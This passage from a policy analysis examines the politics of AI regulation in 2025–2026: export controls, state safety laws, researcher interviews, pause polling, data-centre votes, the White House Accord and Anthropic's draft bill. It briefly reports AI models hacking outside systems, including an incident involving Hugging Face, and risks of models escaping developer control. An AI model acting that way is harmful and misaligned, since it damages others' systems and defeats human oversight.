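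Anthropic has supported the controls just as consistently. In April 2025 it wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". The companies' interests explain much of the disagreement. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, while Anthropic loses none and benefits from slower competitors, though it gives national security as its reason for supporting the controls.

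The US government has loosened and tightened the controls several times. President Trump cancelled a planned worldwide licensing system in May 2025, let Nvidia sell the H20 again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Controls on the most advanced chips have still lasted four years under two presidents, and they don't obviously hurt any important American group other than the sellers.

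### What the opposition depends on

| Measure | When it acts | Who must comply | Heaviest burden | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Before training until after release | A few developers; large cloud providers | Audits, duty to withhold dangerous models, large penalties | Never became law |
| SB 53 | Internal use and release | A few developers | Disclosure, incident reports | In force |
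| RAISE Act, as first passed | Mainly release | A few developers | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Replaced before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Internal use and release | A few developers | Disclosure, incident reports | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Use | Developers and many ordinary businesses | Assessments, duty of care | Replaced before taking effect |
| EU model rules | Training until after release | Model developers, with stricter duties for about a dozen | Risk assessment, documentation | In force |
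| EU high-risk rules | Sale and use | Thousands of organisations | Conformity checks, human oversight | Postponed |
| US chip controls | Before training | Chip sellers | Lost sales | In force, with changes |

Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules, which govern how AI is used, did worse than the EU's model rules, which apply during training. This suggests that the stage at which a rule acts doesn't decide how much opposition it meets. If it did, the rules on use should have had the easiest time.

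The number of organisations that must comply fits the outcomes better. Both of the troubled rules on use required work from thousands of organisations that do not consider themselves AI companies and had never prepared for AI regulation. A hospital that buys scheduling software, for example, has no AI safety team. The disclosure laws applied to frontier developers, which do have safety teams, and mostly required them to write down and publish what they said they were already doing.

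SB 1047 is the exception because it covered few companies but still failed. Its potential penalties and its duty to withhold dangerous models are plausible reasons. The original RAISE Act had similar features, which were later removed. Liability also caused trouble in Colorado. There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each feature contributed.

Rules on use do not always meet strong opposition. Newsom signed a dozen or more bills on specific risks in the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and many states have restricted deceptive deepfakes in elections. A deepfake law costs a hospital or a bank nothing, and few companies want to defend the people it targets. OpenAI suggested that states regulate bias in hiring, which would also put fairly little burden on OpenAI because employers would do most of the compliance work.

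The assumption may still be correct for frontier developers. Much of the pressure on Colorado came from other businesses, and none of the laws in the table limits how much computation a developer may use or how capable a model may become. Legislators have seldom proposed such a limit, probably because they expect it to fail. Several companies fought hard against SB 1047, which would have let them train any model they liked if they took precautions, so they would probably resist an actual limit more strongly than any rule so far. Hospitals and banks would have much less reason to oppose one.

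### What researchers told interviewers

Researchers disagreed about SB 1047 almost as much as companies did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, equally prominent, opposed it. Public disputes like this mostly involve famous people, so interviews are useful for learning what other researchers think.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered AI that helps to build better AI, and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement keeps getting faster. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three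 worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, usually because it would speed up every other danger. The fear that regulation and human understanding would fall behind came up in 17 transcripts. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies were. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That stigma may be fading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and many other academics.

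Agreement about the danger did not produce agreement about limits. The interviewers asked about "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crossed them. Participants were split, and even supporters saw three difficulties:

- A precise threshold, such as a score on a test, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure.
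- Checking compliance could be "a nightmare", in the words of one researcher at a frontier company, and might require unjustifiable surveillance.
- A limit that comes too early may block useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

A former employee of a frontier developer called fixed limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favoured transparency. But in the detailed results, only five of the 25 clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. Both findings can be true, because someone can want both disclosure and limits. Only the second finding is about choosing between them, and five people are not much evidence that researchers would rather have disclosure than limits.

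Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models in-house, limits on release would not cover the models that worried these researchers most. Disclosure would help only if it covered internal use, and several participants proposed compulsory reports on automated research inside companies.

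The sample is small and far from random. People who accept an invitation to discuss intelligence explosions have probably thought about them more than most, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. The interviews are a more reliable guide to researchers' reasons than to how many hold each view.

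### A request to pause one kind of research

In December 2026 a dispute began over a much narrower limit. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

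*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so even the request is not an agreed fact.

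In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

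The statement defended the research on the grounds that defenders need time to act and that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it. It did not announce a pause. The companies thus accepted limits on who could see the results and on what their models would do for others, but they did not publicly accept any limits on looking for weaknesses themselves.

They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies and says researchers should be careful about how they disclose a weakness in a system people are using. But Goldwasser distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, which she says would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The article discloses that she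 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common in her field. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had also welcomed AI that is good at finding such flaws. Engineers are already replacing the internet's old encryption, so they can still change the replacements if AI finds a weakness in them.

Whether a pause would help depends largely on how a rival would learn of the weaknesses. If Chinese researchers would soon find them independently, defenders would lose time and gain nothing by pausing. A pause would make sense until security improved if China would have to steal the findings from an American company, because every new result would give thieves more to take. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for Goldwasser's view, although both had models that few others could match.

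The companies' response is weak evidence of how they would treat a general limit on training, because code-breaking research brings in hardly any revenue. VandeHei's claim about the NSA may be more important. He writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If he is right, frontier developers have been subject to a form of release approval and have not fought it publicly, perhaps partly because it is secret. When a delay is kept private, a company does not have to tell its investors that the government's judgment of its product caused it.

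## Does the public object more to limits on development or to limits on use?

Surveys show broad support for regulating AI, but few include questions that compare one kind of limit with another. Voters can sometimes push through a law that companies oppose, so a limit on training might pass if the public wanted it enough.

### An experiment on aims and authorities

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, the method Montfort and colleagues used on Swiss climate packages. Each person read short, balanced accounts of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose between nine pairs of proposals for regulating it. The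 proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That figure understates the preference, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 percent of the time. When the aims differed, people chose safety in roughly 60 percent of pairs. Government authority and international rules each made people only about 3 points more likely to choose a proposal.

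Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but this could be due to chance. They had the strongest preference for government authority of any country, and they preferred national rules. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most for a global slowdown, were the two countries where people did not show a preference for international rules.

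About 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check, but the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. A bigger limitation here is that Lundgren and Tallberg compared aims and authorities and did not test limits on development against limits on use. A rule to strengthen people's safety could cap training or ban police from using face recognition. All three settings in the experiment were uses of AI.

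### A pause is popular until people have an alternative

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The polls differ more among people who gave an opinion. Pew's figure rises to 75 percent if the 16 percent who were not sure are left out, whereas 99 percent of people in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow".

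In other 2026 polls, the share who said AI is moving too fast ranged from half of voters (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026) to 71 percent of Americans (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The differences between pollsters are too large to infer a trend from these numbers. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want the government to slow it down.

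Three pollsters asked more directly about stopping development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports the results of a simple question for or against a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked about superhuman AI. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute made people choose between policies and also asked about testing.

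| What people considered | Pollster, date and sample | In favour | Against, or preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 US adults | 67% | 16% |
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | 64% | 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
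| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or compulsory safeguards | Same survey | 21% | 66% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Same survey | 71% | 13% |
| A formal safety review before release | Same survey | 65% | 19% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Same survey | 59% | 23% |

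When pollsters ask about each measure separately, a pause is about as popular as testing. People prefer safeguards by three to one only when they have to choose between safeguards and a ban. Support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when safeguards became the alternative, even though both questions described the ban almost identically. Many of the 63 percent were therefore probably rejecting a world without AI rules. The AI Policy Institute also interprets the result this way.

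This resembles the crowding out that researchers found with carbon taxes, but a forced choice can't show whether people would stop wanting a ban once safeguards were in place, because someone may prefer safeguards and still want a ban. The safeguards option was also very attractive because it said companies would have to prevent AI from "evading human control", without mentioning that they might not know how. People who want to restrict training usually doubt that such safeguards would work. A voter who believed the safeguards would work as described had little reason to choose a ban.

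The survey question with a "No regulation" option comes closest to comparing limits on development with limits on use. Under that option, developers had no special duties and "all responsibility for illegal activity" fell on users, which roughly amounts to punishing harmful uses and leaving development alone. Respondents preferred a development ban, by 63 percent to 17. But many of them probably reacted to the label "No regulation". A fairer test would have offered new bans on particular uses as the alternative.

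People can also support several measures without having thought about how they fit together. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, so at least a third must have supported both. Those positions are consistent if these people want a pause followed by slow development, but they may just want more caution and accept any measure that sounds cautious.

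Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to produce especially large majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This is a condition on development, and four times as many people accepted it as chose the ban over safeguards. But some people agree with almost any reasonable statement. To reduce this problem, the scale of support for slowing AI in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included the opposite statement, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", so that people who agreed with everything would not appear to favour a slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's three statements about control were all worded in the same direction, and one included the claim that there was "a serious risk" of losing control.

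Support for regulating the use of AI is also high, although pollsters ask about it in vague terms. In March 2026, 74 percent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. In the same poll, 76 percent said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. Many people may understand "the use of AI" to mean AI in general, so these figures do not prove that they want particular uses banned.

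None of these polls found a majority against either kind of limit. Respondents most clearly prefer to let development continue under mandatory safeguards. This agrees with the main result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Voters have less settled views about whether states or Congress should impose the safeguards. Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents, 16 percent would forbid states to regulate AI, 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them do so until Congress passes a law. The institute adds the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But 66 percent chose an answer under which state rules could end once Congress acts. The question did not cover whether people would accept preemption by a weaker national law.

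### What people would give up

Verasight's question about a pause mentions no downsides, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. Neither do the AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban. The institute's report says its central questions stated the counterargument, but the exact wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the three choices between a ban, safeguards and no regulation did not include it.

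The questions about testing did include drawbacks. Fifty-nine percent of people supported government tests even after reading that they might slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over private companies. A formal review still had 65 percent support after a warning about red tape and slower innovation. After a warning that China might carry on without restrictions, 55 percent supported shared international safety standards and 26 percent opposed them.

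These results show that a majority can still support testing after hearing an objection, but they don't measure how much each objection reduces support, because the questions concerned different policies and everyone read the same warnings. To find out, a pollster could ask half the sample about a pause and the other half about the same pause with a warning that it might delay a cancer drug. Opponents of restrictions often emphasise such losses, so the answer would be useful to both them and supporters of a pause.

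Competition with China seems to reduce support for a slowdown considerably. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But Goddard reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) that respondents were split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Trump voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

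In the AP-NORC poll of the same month, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is compatible with Politico's result because people rated each goal separately and could call both important without choosing between them. Politico's respondents had to consider a trade-off, which a government would face if it slowed down alone.

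Party differences also depend on whose development the measure would slow. Given a choice between a ban on more powerful systems and no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban. But more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, by 72 percent to 61 percent. Republicans may be more open to a limit on development if it applies to China too, though they were also less enthusiastic about shared international standards, which 49 percent supported.

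### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on actual restrictions rather than answering a poll. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction in various ways. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters sided against data centres almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

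These votes are weak evidence of support for slowing AI. A resident who worries about electricity bills might be happy for AI to improve faster as long as the company builds its data centre somewhere else. Companies often can, so a local ban may move computing power without reducing it. Data centres also run finished models for customers, so limiting them affects use as well as training. Campaigners were most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition was already organised, so the results aren't a reliable measure of national opinion.

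Local votes on data centres are still better evidence than polls in one respect, because a town that rejects a data centre may lose tax revenue and construction jobs, while a person loses nothing by telling a pollster they support a pause. If enough towns refuse, they can also delay AI development, whether or not voters intended that.

Some opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them without AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the second option included rules on safety, security, transparency and job protection, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose to allow them. Support for the ban was 19 points lower with those rules, even though none of them would reduce power bills or water use.

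The people who changed their answers would accept the data centre if the AI inside it were regulated, so a campaign for a slowdown could not depend on their support. Residents who object because of their electricity bills might accept it if the company paid for its own power supply. An alliance between local opponents and people who fear advanced AI could therefore win elections and then split when a developer offered terms that satisfied the local opponents.

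### Would anyone change their vote?

Supporters of a pause seem to feel more strongly than opponents. In Verasight's poll, 36 percent strongly favoured a pause and only about 5 percent strongly opposed it. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Neither question measured whether AI mattered more to respondents than prices, health care or immigration. A politician would need to know that before taking a risk over AI.

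Shortly before the midterm elections, Mousicos wrote in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That many people could change an election if they voted on the issue, but plenty of voters vote for their own party despite opposing some of what it does.

They also had no obvious party to switch to. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Even among Republicans, 54 percent thought AI was developing too fast, so neither party can count on this worry to win over the other's supporters. Primaries did not always offer a choice either, since Alex Bores and the rival who beat him had both campaigned on AI safety. Public opinion will probably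 have more influence when candidates disagree about a specific restriction and voters know where each one stands.

### More users and more worry

Barnett expects people to depend more on AI over time, which would make restrictions harder to adopt. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania provide some support for this. In June and July 2026, 63 percent of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of non-users (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Heavy users were also the least likely to say so in February and March.

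If everyone became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do now, the share who thought the government had done too little would fall only from 68 to 63 percent. Even this drop may overstate the effect of use, because people who already liked AI were probably more likely to become heavy users.

So far, use and worry have grown together. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. The share of heavy users who wanted more regulation rose from 60 to 63 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, though a change that small could be chance.

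Young adults use AI the most and worry about it the least. The Fox News poll found voters under 30 three times as likely to use it monthly as those 65 and over. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. Half of the younger group preferred compulsory government review to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. But Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, and that the change was especially large among young adults. Many of them are looking for their first jobs, and their views of AI's effect on jobs were among those that worsened. Support for rules will therefore not necessarily decline as this generation of regular users grows older.

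A ban on a particular use of AI will probably become less popular as more people come to rely on that use, but a limit on training need not take away anything they already use. The public might therefore accept a limit on development more easily than a ban on a popular use, even though frontier developers would probably fight it harder. Companies would have a strong incentive to tell their customers what the next model could have done for them.

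## Have the first AI rules led to stricter ones?

The US government relied mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies in the summer of 2023 and again in December 2026. In between, it introduced compulsory reporting and then abolished it. The European Union moved toward stricter rules, and can now fine a frontier developer or restrict its models. The order of events alone is weak evidence that mild rules lead to stricter ones, because a strict measure may follow a mild one without being caused by it.

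| Date | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies promise the White House to test their models | No |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report large training runs | Yes, until January 2025 |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI rules | Never became law |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Yes, at first without fines |
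| 2 June 2026 | President Trump invites developers to let the government examine models before release | No |
| 12 June 2026 | The government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Yes |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No |
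| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | No |

### Promises, duties and repeal

The companies that signed in 2023 promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, to protect the weights from theft, and to publish what the models could and could not do. The White House (2023) called these promises "an important bridge to government action" and said it was already preparing an executive order.

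Biden's order turned some of these promises into reporting duties, but it didn't require any company to pass a test or stop training. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take 11.6 days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, so the two rules covered roughly the same companies.

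The close match between the promises and the duties is weak evidence of policy sequencing, because the same officials planned both. The order that imposed the duties would probably have followed even if some companies had refused to sign. The promises may still have made the order easier to defend, because a company that had publicly agreed to test its models could hardly object to telling the government the results.

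The duties had a weak legal basis. As the Mercatus Center pointed out, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers for national defence. Congress never voted on the duties, so Trump could repeal them without its approval on his first day in office. German manufacturers had built businesses on solar subsidies, but no company had built one on the reports, so hardly anyone with money or influence had a reason to defend the duties.

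### A new model revives government testing

The Trump administration then left frontier developers largely alone until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The announcement caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Less than two months later, Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release.

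An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, explicitly rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing.

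Trump's scheme only partly resembles the Biden requirement he had revoked 17 months earlier, though PPC Land described it as closely mirroring that requirement. Biden's order made companies submit test results but not the models themselves, while Trump's lets officials have the model if the company agrees. Trump's order also selects models by their cyber capabilities alone, whereas Biden's also covered biological weapons and models that could copy themselves. A revival of the old policy would probably have kept those subjects, so the focus on hacking suggests that Mythos was the main cause of the new order.

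Earlier policy did supply some of the means to carry out the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. CPO Magazine quotes a software security executive who says that CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before the order, and that Mythos accelerated the return to examining models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI's experts to play a meaningful part in the new reviews. The government could still have written the order without them, but would have had fewer people able to carry it out.

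Ten days after ruling out licensing under this scheme, the government used an export control directive to force two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The directive, which it received on 12 June, ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The government acted because users could get around the models' safeguards and search for software flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competitors' models had it too.

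This was the strictest federal action of the period, and it did not depend on any of the earlier AI measures. Officials used export controls, which are much older, because they were available. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance and future policy. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products in a day may be more willing to submit its next model for voluntary review.

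The voluntary scheme may also have become stricter in practice. In June, Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials would use the reviews to extract concessions from developers. VandeHei later claimed that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which, if true, would suggest that they did. That would be the best American example of a mild measure leading to a strict one, but the public cannot check the claim because the tests and thresholds are classified.

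### Six companies and four layers of control

By September 2026, Mythos was no longer the government's only AI concern. OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, and one incident involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the White House Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page document.

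Each company is supposed to have four layers of checks, which include evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no dates until the companies met the president's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

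- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These deadlines clearly followed from the earlier measure, since they put dates on promises the companies had already made. They made the accord more precise but not binding. The companies hire their own auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord adds board oversight but has fewer signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

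The accord could lead to a law or take the place of one. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when nearly every company joined, and almost all the leading American developers have joined the accord. The auditors' findings might restore some of that demand if people outside the companies can read them.

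### What Congress offered in return for overriding the states

While federal rules were introduced and then dropped, states passed disclosure laws, and opponents tried to get Congress to preempt them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety rules in exchange, and critics argued that it would endanger children online, according to K-12 Dive. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

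Later proposals offered more. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Unions, consumer groups and many House Democrats opposed the freeze. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

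In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the larger draft. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. Its sponsors also want uniform national standards so that rules don't vary from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

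State laws therefore seem to have helped prompt proposals for stricter federal rules. Companies and their allies wanted to get rid of the patchwork of state laws, and after the defeat in 2025 they had to offer something in return. The audits in the FRONTIER Act go further than California's SB 53. But these were only proposals, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

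Even a temporary freeze on states' powers could do harm if restrictions must come soon, because it might be too late for effective restrictions by the time states regained those powers.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers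 could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

This was stricter in some respects than the state laws in force, since SB 53 has no outside evaluators and gives nobody the power to block a model. Critics compared it with what might have passed instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today, and might use up a rare opportunity to pass something stronger.

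Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a reply. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes it at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The two disagreed mainly about preemption, the power to block models and the damage threshold.

Cimino said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. The draft let states protect children and whistleblowers, and it kept their ordinary liability law. Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. Mowshowitz replied that the draft's standard was not very strong.

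Cimino compared the blocking power to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. A court could act quickly while still protecting companies from abuse. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He noted that even under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. Cimino's better answer to Hashim was that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If the final text said so, the government could still act as it did against Fable 5.

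The damage threshold came from California. In SB 53 it helps define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, while in Anthropic's draft it would limit when the government could act. Under the draft, officials who expected a model to cause $300 million in damage through hacking could not use the power. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz thinks the politics have changed since California chose the numbers, partly because there are now real incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, to compare them with.

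Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei's ideas about pacing, for example, were so new that the company had not worked out how to write them into law. But that makes preemption riskier, because Congress would restrict the states before anyone knew what a good limit on development looked like.

Preemption can block a stricter rule even if nobody becomes complacent. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing a strict law later and a large state independently has a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that either law would work, since developers rarely make a separate model for one state. The chance of getting at least one is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent. If a mild national law rules out the state route, it must raise the chance in Congress from 20 to more than 44 percent to make a strict law more likely overall. A law that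 preempted only disclosure rules would do much less damage. Critics reacted so strongly to a draft that Anthropic described as a basis for discussion because the result depends heavily on wording.

### Europe wrote the later step into the first law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, moved from disclosure to enforcement without needing a new vote. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act for a year before they could be fined. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

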